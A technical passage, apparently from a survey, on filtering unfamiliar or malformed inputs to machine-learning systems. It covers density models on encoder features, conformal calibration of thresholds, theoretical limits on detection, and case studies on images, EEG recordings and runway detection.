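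| Features | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Damaged CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| All three combined | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

No reversal appears here, but each encoder scores poorly on one of the datasets. In the same comparison, methods that run a diffusion model on pixels scored 0.81 to 0.99 on SVHN but only 0.56 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100, where the good and bad images have the same colours and textures but show different things.

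DINOv2's features evidently still carry traces of damage to a photograph, but the density model fails to use them. In Bhuyan's paper, the density model scored 0.569 on damaged photographs, while measuring the distance to the nearest training images in the same features detected the damage with an AUROC of 0.867. Bhuyan instead attributes the low score to lost information, since DINOv2's designers wanted features that stay the same when an image is damaged.

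Engineers can look for such weaknesses before they have any bad inputs. Bhuyan blurred good images, added noise and measured how far the average log-likelihood fell. It fell by 4,171 for ResNet-50, 282 for CLIP and 93 for DINOv2, and these results correctly predicted the three models' order on damaged photographs. The test set also contains blur and noise, so the prediction was fairly easy. To check for other faults, such as fog or a failing sensor, engineers would have to imitate them.

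Bhuyan combines the encoders with much the same rule as SITN, so a low score from any one encoder is enough to reject an image. The rule converts each log-likelihood to the share of good images that score lower, then takes the smallest share as the final score. With three encoders, a good image has three chances to be rejected by mistake. If the encoders were independent, the filter would need a threshold of about 0.017 instead of 0.05 to keep rejections of good images to 5%.

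That stricter threshold can make the combination worse than a single encoder. Bhuyan proves that the combination catches at least as many bad inputs as any one encoder at the same threshold, but the combination needs a stricter threshold to match a single encoder's false positive rate. With CIFAR-100 as the good data, the combination scored 0.806 on SVHN, while CLIP alone scored 0.903, because the other two encoders mostly added false alarms.

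### Errors that better features leave

Li and colleagues measured how much of the error in feature methods comes from the features. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and, for each set of OOD images, trained a linear classifier on the features of both good and bad images. A real filter lacks this advantage because the bad inputs aren't available beforehand. The classifier still made errors on difficult sets, and Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible. The result applies only to linear classifiers, and a more flexible one might separate some of the remaining images.

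A second source of error is that the Mahalanobis distance weights every direction in the features equally after adjusting for its spread. Suppose bad inputs differ from good ones by five standard deviations in one feature and not at all in the others. With that feature alone, the AUROC is almost 1.00. Adding 99 irrelevant features lowers it to about 0.87, and adding 999 lowers it to about 0.65, because the random variation they add to the squared distance partly hides the difference.

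When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they used the bad images to find those directions, and the 32 that helped most with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes that ImageNet lacks, made detection of textures and of plants and animals considerably worse. Engineers who know which faults to expect could choose features to suit them, or design features by hand, but a filter for unknown faults has to keep directions that are irrelevant to most faults.

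Larger encoders reduce both errors slowly. The largest encoder Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six practical detectors did worse than that limit. Using the bad images to choose the directions would have closed much of the gap.

Their experiments are also a reason to be careful with high scores from pretrained encoders. Some networks had already been trained on a larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn, and their detection scores jumped although their accuracy on ImageNet barely changed. An encoder trained on images from across the internet has very probably seen house numbers and faces. Engineers may fairly use that, but a high AUROC on SVHN is then little evidence that the encoder will help detect a fault that appears nowhere online, such as a broken chip in a new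 camera.

### What each choice is likely to miss

A density fitted to raw pixels is good at catching added noise, but it tends to miss blur. It also tends to miss changes that matter only because of what the picture shows, such as turning a photograph upside down. The flow fitted to a street-scene network's activations did detect upside-down images, although street scenes may be an easier test because the sky is nearly always at the top.

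A density model fitted to features is likely to miss whatever the encoder learned to ignore. With a general encoder, it often misses changes in colour, brightness or fine detail that leave the subject recognisable. With the task model's own features, it can also miss a new kind of object that resembles a known one.

Preparing an image for an encoder can also hide faults. If a filter shrinks an X-ray from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 by averaging, each new pixel combines about 21 old ones, and random noise becomes about 4.6 times weaker. The filter then scores a cleaner image than the one the task model receives. If the filter's software rescales every image to between 0 and 1, it may correct a pixel-scale error that still reaches the task model. Range and noise checks therefore have to run on the original file.

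There is less reason to use learned features for a row of weather readings, because the row has few numbers, each already has a meaning, and no encoder trained on photographs applies to it. Plain log-likelihood also tends to work well on such tables. For a long sequence from one barometer, a few hand-chosen features, such as the spread and the largest step between readings, would cover the faults that receive too high a density when the model is fitted to raw readings, provided someone has anticipated them.

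## Setting the threshold

A density model gives each input a score, whether it works on raw inputs or on features, but engineers still have to decide which scores should stop an input. The usual procedure needs only good inputs:

1. Keep some good inputs out of the density model's training.
2. Score them with the finished model.
3. Choose the false positive rate that the system can tolerate.
4. Put the threshold at the matching quantile of the scores.

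With 1,000 held-out barometer readings and a tolerable false-rejection rate of 5%, the threshold is roughly the 50th-lowest log-likelihood. Unlike the earlier threshold of −5.1, it doesn't depend on the bell curve being exactly right. A threshold taken from the training scores would usually be too high and cause the filter to reject more than 5% of good readings, because a flexible model scores its training inputs higher than new ones.

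### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value makes this procedure exact even with few held-out inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study how to use it to find outliers. The held-out inputs form a calibration set of size $n$, and a new input gets the p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as extreme as the new score}}{n + 1}$$

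When the score is a log-likelihood, "at least as extreme" means equal or lower. The filter rejects the input if $p$ is at most the tolerable rate $\alpha$.

Suppose nine held-out barometer readings, used for calibration, score −3.2, −3.3, −3.3, −3.3, −3.5, −3.7, −3.9, −4.3 and −4.8. A new reading of 996 millibars scores −4.7. Only one calibration score is as low, so $p = (1+1)/10 = 0.2$. The mistaken reading of 760 scores lower than all nine, so $p = (1+0)/10 = 0.1$. A filter with $\alpha = 0.1$ accepts the first reading and rejects the second. With $\alpha = 0.05$ it could never reject anything, because nine calibration readings can't produce a p-value below 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the filter needs at least 99 calibration readings to be able to reject anything.

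The formula works because, if the new reading is good, all ten readings come from the same process and are equally likely to have the lowest score. The new reading has the lowest score one time in ten, so the filter wrongly rejects 10% of good readings on average. This reasoning doesn't depend on the density being accurate, so the rate also holds for a poor model.

It requires the ten readings to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent readings from one unchanging process meet this requirement, but a new reading from a storm and nine from the calm week before it do not.

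### How many calibration inputs to use

The 10% false positive rate is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. The rate for the one set they have may be higher or lower by chance. According to a result that Bates and colleagues quote, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n + 1 - \ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down.

With 100 calibration inputs and a target of 10%, about one calibration set in 18 gives a rate above 15%. With 1,600 inputs, fewer than one set in 100 gives a rate above 12%. Low targets are harder to hit in relative terms, because the spread of the rate, as a fraction of the target, scales as $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. With 1,600 inputs and a target of 1%, about 3% of sets give a rate above 1.5%.

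Engineers who want more certainty can use the adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues, which are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a share of 90%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. Because the adjusted p-values are higher, the filter rejects fewer inputs and misses more bad ones.

SITN, which tests the noise behind an image, uses the same idea but has two statistics to combine. Bomatter and colleagues therefore split the calibration images in half. The first half turns each statistic into a quantile, and the second half sets the threshold on the larger of the two quantiles. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the false positive rate is at most

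$$\alpha + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

This bound is loose. With 5,000 calibration images, a target of 5% and $\delta = 0.05$, it only ensures a rate below about 20%. The measured rates on CIFAR-10 stayed close to their targets, which is consistent with the Beta distribution. With 2,500 images in the second half, that distribution puts the rate within one percentage point of 5% for most calibration sets.

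The split calibration also does not require the two statistics to be independent. When Bomatter and colleagues combined two tests that both check for departures from a bell curve, a formula that assumes independence rejected far fewer good images than intended, while the split calibration remained accurate.

### No guarantee against missed bad inputs

Calibrating on good inputs doesn't limit how many bad ones get through. A filter that assigned scores at random would have the same false positive rate after calibration, but it would catch only 5% of bad inputs. A density filter catches none of the readings from the barometer stuck at 1,013, because they always get a p-value of 1.

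Bomatter and colleagues say they can't control the rate of missed inputs without making assumptions about the source of the bad inputs. They analyse one case, in which the noise behind bad images follows a bell curve with the wrong spread. Changing the spread doesn't affect the independence test's ratio, so that test can't detect these images, and SITN depends on the normality test alone.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether any training procedure could give a general guarantee. They call detection learnable if a single procedure, using only good inputs, approaches the best available filter as the training set grows, for every allowed pair of good and bad sources. They prove that no such procedure exists if every pair is allowed.

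One obstacle is overlap between good and bad inputs. Suppose a fault produces only readings above 1,013 millibars, where half of the good readings also lie, and that good and faulty readings can't be told apart in that range. If 10% of all readings are faulty, accepting everything gives 10% errors, while rejecting everything above 1,013 gives 45%. If 60% are faulty, accepting everything gives 60% errors, while rejecting everything above 1,013 gives only 20%. The best filter therefore depends on how common the fault is, which can't be estimated from training data that contains no faults.

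Removing the overlap isn't enough, because a finite training set leaves gaps that may contain bad inputs or good ones that haven't appeared yet. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can still be impossible when the filters have limited complexity. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the result to filters of any complexity, and to a weaker kind of learning that sets no fixed limit on the number of training inputs.

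Some further knowledge about the bad inputs makes detection learnable. Suppose engineers know that every faulty reading is more than 50 millibars from any pressure the weather can produce. The filter can then accept everything within 50 millibars of a training reading without ever accepting a fault. It wrongly rejects a good reading only when no training reading is that close, which happens less often as data accumulates. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that knowing such a minimum distance is enough, and that if good and bad inputs don't overlap, a limit on how abruptly the density of either can change is also enough. They suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have such properties.

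Fang and colleagues also prove that, for filters that are fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the theorem is little help with a realistic training set. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for the AUROC, so they hold even when no threshold has to be chosen, and concludes that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

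### When bad inputs are rare

Most of the inputs a filter rejects can be good, even when its false positive rate is low. Suppose that 1,000 of a million inputs are malformed, and that the filter catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It rejects 950 malformed inputs and 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones, so only 950 of its 10,940 rejections, or 8.7%, are correct.

If 100,000 of the million inputs were malformed, the same filter with the same threshold would be right in 91% of its rejections. Neither the AUROC nor the calibration procedure accounts for this difference.

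For half of the rejections to be correct in the first case, engineers would have to lower the false positive rate to about 0.1% and still catch 950 malformed inputs. By the rule for the spread, checking a rate this low with a typical error of a tenth of the target takes about 100,000 calibration inputs.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure directly limits the expected share of mistakes among the rejected inputs. It sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and rejects the first $k$ inputs. With ten inputs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on. If the four lowest p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.02 and 0.3, the procedure rejects three inputs.

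Bates and colleagues prove that this works with conformal p-values, although all of them depend on the same calibration set. On average, at most a share $\alpha$ of the rejections are mistakes. For the million inputs, setting $\alpha$ to 10% would require p-values of about 0.0001, which are impossible with fewer than about 9,500 calibration inputs. If the score doesn't separate the malformed inputs well enough to give them such low p-values, the procedure leaves most of them in.

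### Setting the threshold by cost

A false positive rate of 5% is a convention, and some systems can tolerate losing far more good inputs than others. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and treated rejection as a problem of weighing losses. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) analysed how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more characters.

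The reasoning behind Chow's rule is short. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer nothing and a rejection $c$. If the most probable class has probability $p_{\max}$, answering costs $1 - p_{\max}$ on average. The system should therefore reject the input when

$$p_{\max} < 1 - c$$

With $c = 0.2$, the model answers only if one class has a probability of at least 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability above 80% doesn't matter, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

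A density can't replace $p_{\max}$ because the rule depends on the chance that the task model's answer is wrong, and a density measures only how rare the input is. A forecast of rain based on a rare storm reading may be almost certainly right, while the classification of a digit halfway between a 0 and a 6 is unreliable even though the digit is familiar. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that a threshold on a ratio of two densities can reproduce Chow's rule. But that ratio depends on the task model's expected loss for each input, so a task-agnostic filter can't compute it.

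Engineers can still apply costs to the question that the filter does address, whether the input is bad. Let $C$ be the cost of accepting a bad reading divided by the cost of rejecting a good one. With $\varepsilon$ as the share of bad readings and $u(x)$ as their density, Bayes' rule implies that the filter should reject a reading when

$$p(x) < C\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,u(x)$$

Suppose one barometer reading in 1,000 is faulty, faulty readings are spread evenly from 540 to 1,100 millibars, and $C$ is 100. The threshold on the log-likelihood is then −8.6. The filter accepts readings from about 980 to 1,046 millibars and rejects 0.1% of the good ones. If $C$ is 1,000, the threshold rises to −6.3 and the filter rejects 1.3% of the good readings.

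The calculation makes the trade-off explicit, but it relies on guesses about how common faults are and how they are distributed. Overestimating the share of faults tenfold moves the threshold as far as overestimating the cost tenfold. If faults cluster at 1,013 millibars, no choice of $C$ corrects the assumption that they spread evenly.

### Tuning on examples of threats

Engineers might set a better threshold by collecting some bad inputs and choosing the value that best separates them from good ones. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* with 24 monitors for image classifiers, one for each combination of three datasets, two network designs and four scores, including the MSP and the Mahalanobis distance. They tested each monitor on nine threats: three sets of images with new classes, three alterations such as blur, and three kinds of attack.

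For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets of images:

- familiar images only;
- familiar images and examples of the threat in the test;
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats;
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats.

Thresholds worked best when the tuning set contained familiar images and the threat used in the test. Adding the other eight threats made the thresholds worse. When engineers don't know the threat, the results favour tuning on familiar images alone, because a general collection of other threats didn't help. Dang and colleagues use an example to explain that a varied collection of threats spreads the scores too widely, which moves the threshold away from the right place for the actual threat.

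These results cast doubt on published tests that tune and evaluate a detector on the same kind of bad input. The results don't transfer directly to an input filter, though. Dang and colleagues wanted each monitor to reject any image that the classifier got wrong, whether or not the image was familiar. Their familiar images therefore included some that the monitor should reject, which could be used for tuning, while a density filter's calibration set contains only inputs that it should accept.

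The thresholds also depended on which measure was optimised. Optimising the F1 score, a popular measure, led to thresholds that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 early experiments, because the tuning sets were so unbalanced. Dang and colleagues got more useful thresholds by optimising the geometric mean of the share of mistakes the monitor catches and the share of correct predictions it accepts. These thresholds caught more mistakes than the common rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions, but they also rejected more correct predictions.

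However, the geometric mean does not account for how rare bad inputs are. The filter that screened a million inputs would score 0.97 out of 1, although 91% of the inputs it rejected were good.

### Thresholds for a stream of inputs

Even at a false positive rate of 1%, a station that reports every five minutes will have at least one false alarm on 94% of days, if the errors are independent. Technicians might therefore prefer to respond only when a group of readings looks wrong.

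Fisher's method, a standard test for whether a group of inputs contains any outliers, adds up the logarithms of their p-values. It assumes the p-values are independent, but they share a calibration set, and an unlucky one shifts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues derive a correction and show that, without it, a nominal 5% chance of a false alarm becomes 20.5% when the calibration set is large and the group is three times its size. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the chance is at least about 72%.

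Good inputs can change too. Suppose engineers calibrate the barometer filter in summer with a false positive rate of 5%, and the average pressure is 10 millibars higher in winter. The filter then rejects 17% of good winter readings. Recalibrating on recent readings fixes this, but if a sensor is slowly failing, its bad readings enter the calibration set and the filter starts to accept them. Engineers can reduce this risk by calibrating separately for each season on readings that a technician has checked.

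#### Thresholds that vary over time

When inputs change on a predictable schedule, the threshold can change with them. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to robots that learn from human demonstrations to do tasks such as folding a towel. Its method, FAIL-Detect, scores the robot's camera images and joint positions throughout a task. It sets the threshold at each moment to the average score from other runs that succeeded, plus a margin, and reports a failure when the robot's score exceeds that threshold.

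For example, the scores of successful runs might stay near 10 while the robot reaches for the towel and rise to 30 while it folds, because a half-folded towel can take many shapes. A constant threshold of 40 would miss a failure that scores 25 during the reach, but thresholds of 15 for the reach and 40 for the fold would catch it.

Engineers can calibrate the threshold on whole runs, which can be exchangeable even though successive moments within a run aren't. In a simple version, they record the most that each successful run's score rises above the average, and use a quantile of these maximums as the margin above the average. The false positive rate then applies to the whole run, however many moments the method checks.

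Xu and colleagues prefer to score observations by mapping them back to noise with a flow and measuring the noise's squared distance from the centre. The method flags only large distances, so it would accept a sequence like the one from the barometer stuck at 1,013.

In tests, the robot sometimes succeeded when it started with a crumpled towel, even though its training data had no such starts. A filter that stopped the robot whenever a start was unfamiliar would have prevented some successful runs.

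#### Testing a batch

Bhumika K and colleagues test a batch of $T$ inputs together. They average the probabilities at selected nodes of a probabilistic circuit over the batch and measure the distance between these averages and the values that the circuit predicts. The circuit can also compute how much the node probabilities vary and correlate, which gives a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The threshold on the distance is approximately

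$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{T} + \frac{z}{T}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal and $z$ is 1.64 for a false positive rate of 5%. The threshold shrinks as the batch grows, and calculating it takes no held-out inputs. The table gives average results for five tabular datasets.

| Inputs in a batch | Bad batches detected | Good batches wrongly rejected |
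|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 17.8% |

The test is useless for single inputs and very effective for batches of 100. But its false positive rate rises well above the 5% target, reaching 82.3% for batches of 1,000 full-size MNIST images. For the tabular datasets, the rate stayed near 6% when the circuit itself generated the data, so the extra rejections come from small errors in the circuit.

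A barometer filter would have the same problem if its average were wrong by 1 millibar. That error hardly affects the test of a single reading. But the average of 1,000 independent readings typically varies by only about 0.3 millibars, so a test of that average with a nominal rate of 5% would reject about 88% of good batches.

Calibrating on real batches would restore the false positive rate, but each batch would count as only one calibration input. With batches of 1,000, a rate of 1% would require at least 99,000 good inputs.

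## What filtering does for the system's error rate

Calibration controls how many good inputs a filter blocks, but users care more about how often the whole system gives a wrong answer. Blocking unfamiliar inputs prevents wrong answers only if the task model tends to fail on them.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should reject the inputs that the task model gets wrong, whether or not they are familiar. They call the set of inputs that a model $f$ gets right its scope:

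$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $\Omega(x)$ is the right answer for $x$. An ideal monitor rejects exactly the inputs outside the scope. A perfect detector of OOD inputs would instead reject unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well and accept familiar ones that the model gets wrong.

Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs to illustrate how filtering can waste correct answers. Their classifier was right on 93.7% of the originals, 80.4% of the photographs brightened by a factor of two, and 37.9% of those brightened by a factor of four. A filter that rejected every photograph brightened by a factor of two would lose about four right answers for each wrong one it prevented.

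To measure the effect more widely, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which is easy in an experiment because the origin of every image is known. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in turn as the familiar data and paired each with nine sets of OOD images: three with new classes, three with alterations such as blur, and three with crafted attacks. With two network designs, this made 54 tests. The detector should do best on new classes, because the classifier is always wrong about a class it doesn't know. Yet in over half of the new-class tests, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It missed more on altered and attacked images, and it also rejected many that the classifier got right.

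These results depend on the share of images that are OOD. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and on every image of a new class. If half of all images show new classes, a perfect detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 1% do, it catches 14%, because most of the errors are then on familiar images.

This is a strong argument against relying on a filter alone, but a weaker one against having a filter. With the perfect detector, the system is wrong on 6.3% of the images it accepts, regardless of how many images show new classes, and engineers can measure that rate before they release the system. Without the detector, the error rate is 7.2% if 1% of the images show new classes and 53% if half of them do, and engineers can't know that share in advance. A monitor can't directly detect whether an answer is wrong, so in practice it has to rely on indirect signs, such as an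 unfamiliar input.

Guérin and colleagues' main demand concerns how monitors are tested. They ranked six monitors by how well each detected OOD images, then by how well each detected the classifier's errors, and the rankings differed. For example, the monitor Outside-the-Box detected the largest share of errors but not of OOD images. All six monitors used the classifier's features or outputs, so the comparison doesn't show where a task-agnostic density model would rank.

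They also suggest fitting a monitor only on the training images that the classifier gets right. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving out misclassified images raised the share of errors that a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77% on average, while the share of its rejections that were errors stayed at about 68%. An input filter could do the same, but it would then no longer be task-agnostic.

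### Mapping an unfamiliar input to familiar ones

*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) raises a similar objection about robots. A robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings may drive just as well under black ones. A density filter would flag the black ceiling as unfamiliar and stop the robot, even though the ceiling's colour doesn't affect collisions. An unfamiliar obstacle on the floor, however, should make the robot cautious.

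Their method keeps a generative model, a VAE, but uses it to translate the image instead of blocking it. The encoder proposes a distribution over 32 hidden numbers $z$ for the odd image $x^*$, and the decoder turns samples of $z$ into images that tend to look like the training data. The result is a distribution over familiar images $x$ that might correspond to the odd one:

$$p(x \mid x^*) = \int p(x \mid z)\, p(z \mid x^*)\, dz$$

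The task model then predicts the time to a collision for each sampled image. If only the wall colour is new, the samples may differ in colour but lead to similar predictions. If the image contains an unknown object, the samples may show different things in its place, so the predictions spread out. The robot asks a person for help when

$$\mu - \beta\sigma < 2 \text{ seconds}$$

where $\mu$ is the average predicted time, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $\beta$ sets how cautious the robot is. With $\beta = 2$ and an average of 5 seconds, the robot drives on if the standard deviation is 1 second and asks for help if it is 2.

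McAllister and colleagues trained a small robot car's model in one building and tested it on images from another. The table shows the percentage of crashes each method prevented when the car drove itself for a given share of the time. They assumed that asking for help always prevents a crash.

| Method | 50% of the time | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE likelihood alone | 23.6 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| One collision predictor | 85.3 | 64.9 | 50.7 |
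| One predictor and likelihood | 81.3 | 35.5 | 7.6 |
| One predictor with translated images | 87.5 | 66.8 | 50.8 |
| Ensemble of predictors | 89.6 | 75.3 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble with translated images | 91.4 | 76.6 | 64.0 |

The likelihood filter did worse than chance. A car that stopped at random half the time should avert roughly half of its crashes, but the filter averted only 23.6%. One possible reason is that images taken just before a car hits a wall show little except the wall, and density models tend to give plain images high likelihoods. Adding the likelihood to the collision predictor also made the predictor worse.

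However, the test put the filter at a disadvantage because every image came from the new building, so likelihood could only be used to rank unfamiliar images against one another. The result is good evidence that likelihood doesn't measure the danger of a crash, but we can't infer much from it about how well the filter would detect a broken camera.

Translation improved the predictions by a few percentage points at most, and it made almost no difference when the car drove itself 90% of the time. In a simulation with traffic cones that were missing from the training data, translation also gave a better balance between safety and independence, at least when the car mostly drove itself.

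McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. The barometer's VAE is an example. Its decoder produces $1013 + 8z$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 6. For the reading of 760 in the wrong unit, even a perfect encoder produces values of $z$ around −20, which decode to about 851 millibars, give or take 5. That pressure is still far outside the training data, and the problem can't be detected from the narrow spread. Translation therefore suits changes in appearance better than malformed data, which a system should reject before translation.

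### Filtering brain recordings

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) measured how well filters detect bad inputs and how filtering affects a medical prediction. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In their main dataset, TUAB, neurologists labelled recordings from more than 2,300 people as normal or abnormal. Bomatter and Gouk cut the recordings into two-second segments with 19 channels and 100 samples a second, so each input has 3,800 numbers. They trained a classifier on the segments and their labels, and a flow-matching model on the segments alone.

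They then imitated five faults that could occur in a clinic, each at three settings:

- Resampling imitates a recorder that takes 125, 150 or 200 samples a second. At 200, a brain rhythm of 10 cycles a second looks like one of 5.
- Channel shuffling imitates electrodes plugged into the wrong sockets, so that an eye blink may seem to come from the back of the head.
- Re-referencing changes the point against which the voltages are measured.
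- High-pass filtering removes slow waves.
- Low-pass filtering removes fast ones.

The table gives AUROCs for the mildest and strongest setting of each fault, except re-referencing, whose settings have no order. "Energy" is another score computed from a classifier's outputs. The averages cover all 15 tests.

| Fault | MSP | Energy | Log-likelihood | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, 125 a second | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.369 | 0.556 | 0.947 |
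| Resampling, 200 a second | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.143 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.549 | 0.494 | 0.607 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.391 | 0.823 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Re-referencing to one electrode | 0.517 | 0.435 | 0.950 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| High-pass, 2 cycles a second | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.475 | 0.503 | 0.604 |
| High-pass, 8 cycles a second | 0.446 | 0.684 | 0.367 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
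| Low-pass, 45 cycles a second | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.461 | 0.505 | 0.822 |
| Low-pass, 15 cycles a second | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.016 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| Average of all 15 tests | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

MSP, the classifier's confidence in its top class, performed close to chance in most tests, and two other output-based scores did little better. SITN, which tests the noise that a flow model recovers from an input, performed best in all 15 tests. It was weakest on mild faults. It barely detected the loss of the slowest waves, and it ranked about a quarter of the pairs wrongly when only two channels were swapped.

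By itself, the density model's raw likelihood averaged no better than MSP. As with images, the model assigned higher likelihoods to smooth inputs. It gave completely flat segments the highest likelihoods and ranked heavily low-passed segments as more normal than real ones in 98% of pairs. A Mahalanobis distance fitted to the classifier's features detected re-referencing to one electrode with an AUROC of 0.851, but did worse than chance on the strongest high-pass filter, with an AUROC of 0.285.

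Bomatter and Gouk found similar results on a second dataset, CAUEEG, with recordings from 1,122 people whom doctors had diagnosed as healthy, mildly impaired or having dementia. DoSE, which checks several statistics of the density model, slightly outperformed SITN in six of the 15 tests on CAUEEG. SITN also worked well on strongly resampled segments after training on only 125 segments from 25 people.

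#### The effect on the diagnosis

To measure the effect on errors, Bomatter and Gouk mixed the TUAB test segments with copies resampled at 200 samples a second. They set SITN's threshold to give a false positive rate of 1%. They also converted MSP into an estimate of the probability that the classifier was right, and withheld predictions when this was below 60%. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the coverage and accuracy, and show numbers of segments out of every 100.

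| Safeguard | Coverage | Accuracy | Right | Wrong | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 67.5% | 67.5 | 32.5 | 0 |
| SITN | 49.5% | 80.7% | 39.9 | 9.6 | 50.5 |
| MSP | 89.2% | 69.3% | 61.8 | 27.4 | 10.8 |
| Both | 43.7% | 84.1% | 36.8 | 6.9 | 56.3 |

On the unchanged segments alone, the classifier's accuracy was 80.5%. The resampled copies reduced it to 67.5%, and SITN brought it back to 80.7%.

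SITN's coverage of 49.5% was close to the 50% that a perfect filter would have had, since half of the segments were faulty. SITN accepted 98.5% of the unchanged segments, which accounts for 49.25 of the 49.5 percentage points. The remaining 0.25 points came from resampled copies, of which it accepted only about 0.5%. About 98.5% of its rejections were therefore correct.

The filter blocked many correct predictions, reducing their number from 67.5 to 39.9. But the classifier was correct on only 54.5% of the resampled copies, in a task where guessing gives 50%. A doctor could not have used those predictions, because nothing distinguished the correct ones from the wrong ones.

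MSP failed on the resampled copies because the classifier was confident about them. MSP withheld 11.9% of the predictions for unchanged segments but only about 9.7% of those for the copies, and the classifier was right on about 55% of the copies that passed. On unchanged segments, MSP was more useful than SITN. It raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8% at 88.1% coverage, while SITN raised it only to 80.8%. SITN's score is a poor guide to which familiar segments the classifier will get wrong, except for the most unusual 1%. With both safeguards, accuracy was 84.1% whether or not the resampled copies were included.

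These results answer part of Guérin and colleagues' objection, since the filter and the classifier's confidence each removed errors that the other missed. But the test applied a severe fault, which SITN detects almost perfectly, to half of the data. If 1% of segments were resampled, accuracy without any safeguard would be 80.2%, so SITN could raise it by only about half a percentage point, and most of its rejections would be mistakes. Some faults, such as low-pass filtering on CAUEEG, also reduced the classifier's accuracy less, so rejecting the affected segments would prevent fewer errors.

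A smaller experiment shows that a filter can reject new people on whom the classifier works well. Nine people imagined moving their left or right hand, and Bomatter and Gouk trained both the classifier and the detectors on data from one of them. SITN was the only method that clearly separated that person from the other eight. The classifier did considerably worse on six of the eight, but it did better on the other two than on the person it was trained on. Rejecting all eight would have prevented many errors, but it would also have excluded the two people on whom the classifier did best. MSP scored those two as the most familiar, but the next most familiar was someone on whom the classifier did worse than guessing.

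### Filtering runway images

The EEG filter needed a large neural network. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler filter on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their filter computes four statistics for each image: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It fits a one-dimensional density to each statistic over the training images and rejects an image if any of the four is in an extreme tail. The filter needs no labels and nothing from the runway detector.

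They combined it with two other monitors. One runs before the detector and checks the aircraft's position and attitude against fixed limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway. The other runs after the detector and checks whether its internal features resemble those from correct detections.

To evaluate them, Dario and colleagues count a prediction as wrong if the detector misses the runway, places it too inaccurately or reports one that isn't there. For $n$ images, they define three measures:

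$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{\text{wrong and rejected}}{n}$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \frac{\text{wrong and accepted}}{n}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{\text{right and rejected}}{n}$$

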